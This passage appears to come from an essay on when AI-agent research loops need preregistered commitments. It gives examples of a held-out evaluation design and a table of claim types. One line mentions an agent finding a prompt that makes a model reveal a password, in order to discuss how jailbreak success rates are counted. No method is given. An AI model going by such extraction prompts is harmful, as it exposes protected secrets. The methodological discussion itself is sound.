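A research loop is useful because it reacts to what it finds. If an agent notices on the first night that all 40 settings fail on blurred images, it should probably drop the settings and study the blur. A rule that held it to the original plan would prevent it from following up on that discovery.

Vaccaro replies that authors can still explore if they label the work as exploratory, and that a planned follow-up can make a surprising result more believable. That logic is right, but Hullman's point about incentives still applies. If reviewers take "exploratory" to mean "weak", authors will invent a hypothesis to avoid the label. To prevent this, conferences would have to tell reviewers that exploratory papers can be worth accepting, and would have to accept some of them.

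Researchers can also let an agent loop search freely and test the results only at the end. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes agents that looked for better ways to combine economic forecasts. The system logged the search, then evaluated the methods on data held back until the search was over. Some of the methods beat the original study's benchmarks. With this design, researchers must decide in advance which data to hold back and how to score the methods, but they don't have to predict which method will perform best.

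### Which claims need a prior commitment?

A prior commitment is most useful when the result is noisy, the agent could have tried many versions, and someone will act on the answer. It matters for reassuring null results as well as exciting positive ones. A company that wants to report that its model is safe could run 40 tests and publish only the one that found no problem.

Requiring these records matters least when anyone can check the result directly, as with a Lean proof. If an agent finds a prompt that makes a model reveal a password, other people can try it. But a claim that such prompts work 30% of the time depends on which prompts the agent counted, so a plan for which prompts to count would help.

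| Claim | Is a prior commitment needed? | What a reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A new method beats an old one by a small margin | Yes | A dated plan, new seeds and a count of all runs |
| A treatment or policy works | Yes | A main outcome named in advance |
| A model is safe, or an effect is absent | Yes | Tests chosen in advance that could have found the problem |
| An earlier finding did or didn't replicate | Yes | A range for agreement, fixed beforehand |
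| A language model used as a measuring tool finds an effect | Yes | A plan for a model not yet released, as Thomas and colleagues propose |
| An old dataset contains an association | Only if the agent hasn't seen the data | Otherwise, alternative analyses, replay or new data |
| An unexpected pattern deserves further study | No | An exploratory label and the run index |
| A theorem is true | No | A proof that others can check |
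| A program is faster, or a particular failure can occur | No | The program or example, for others to run |
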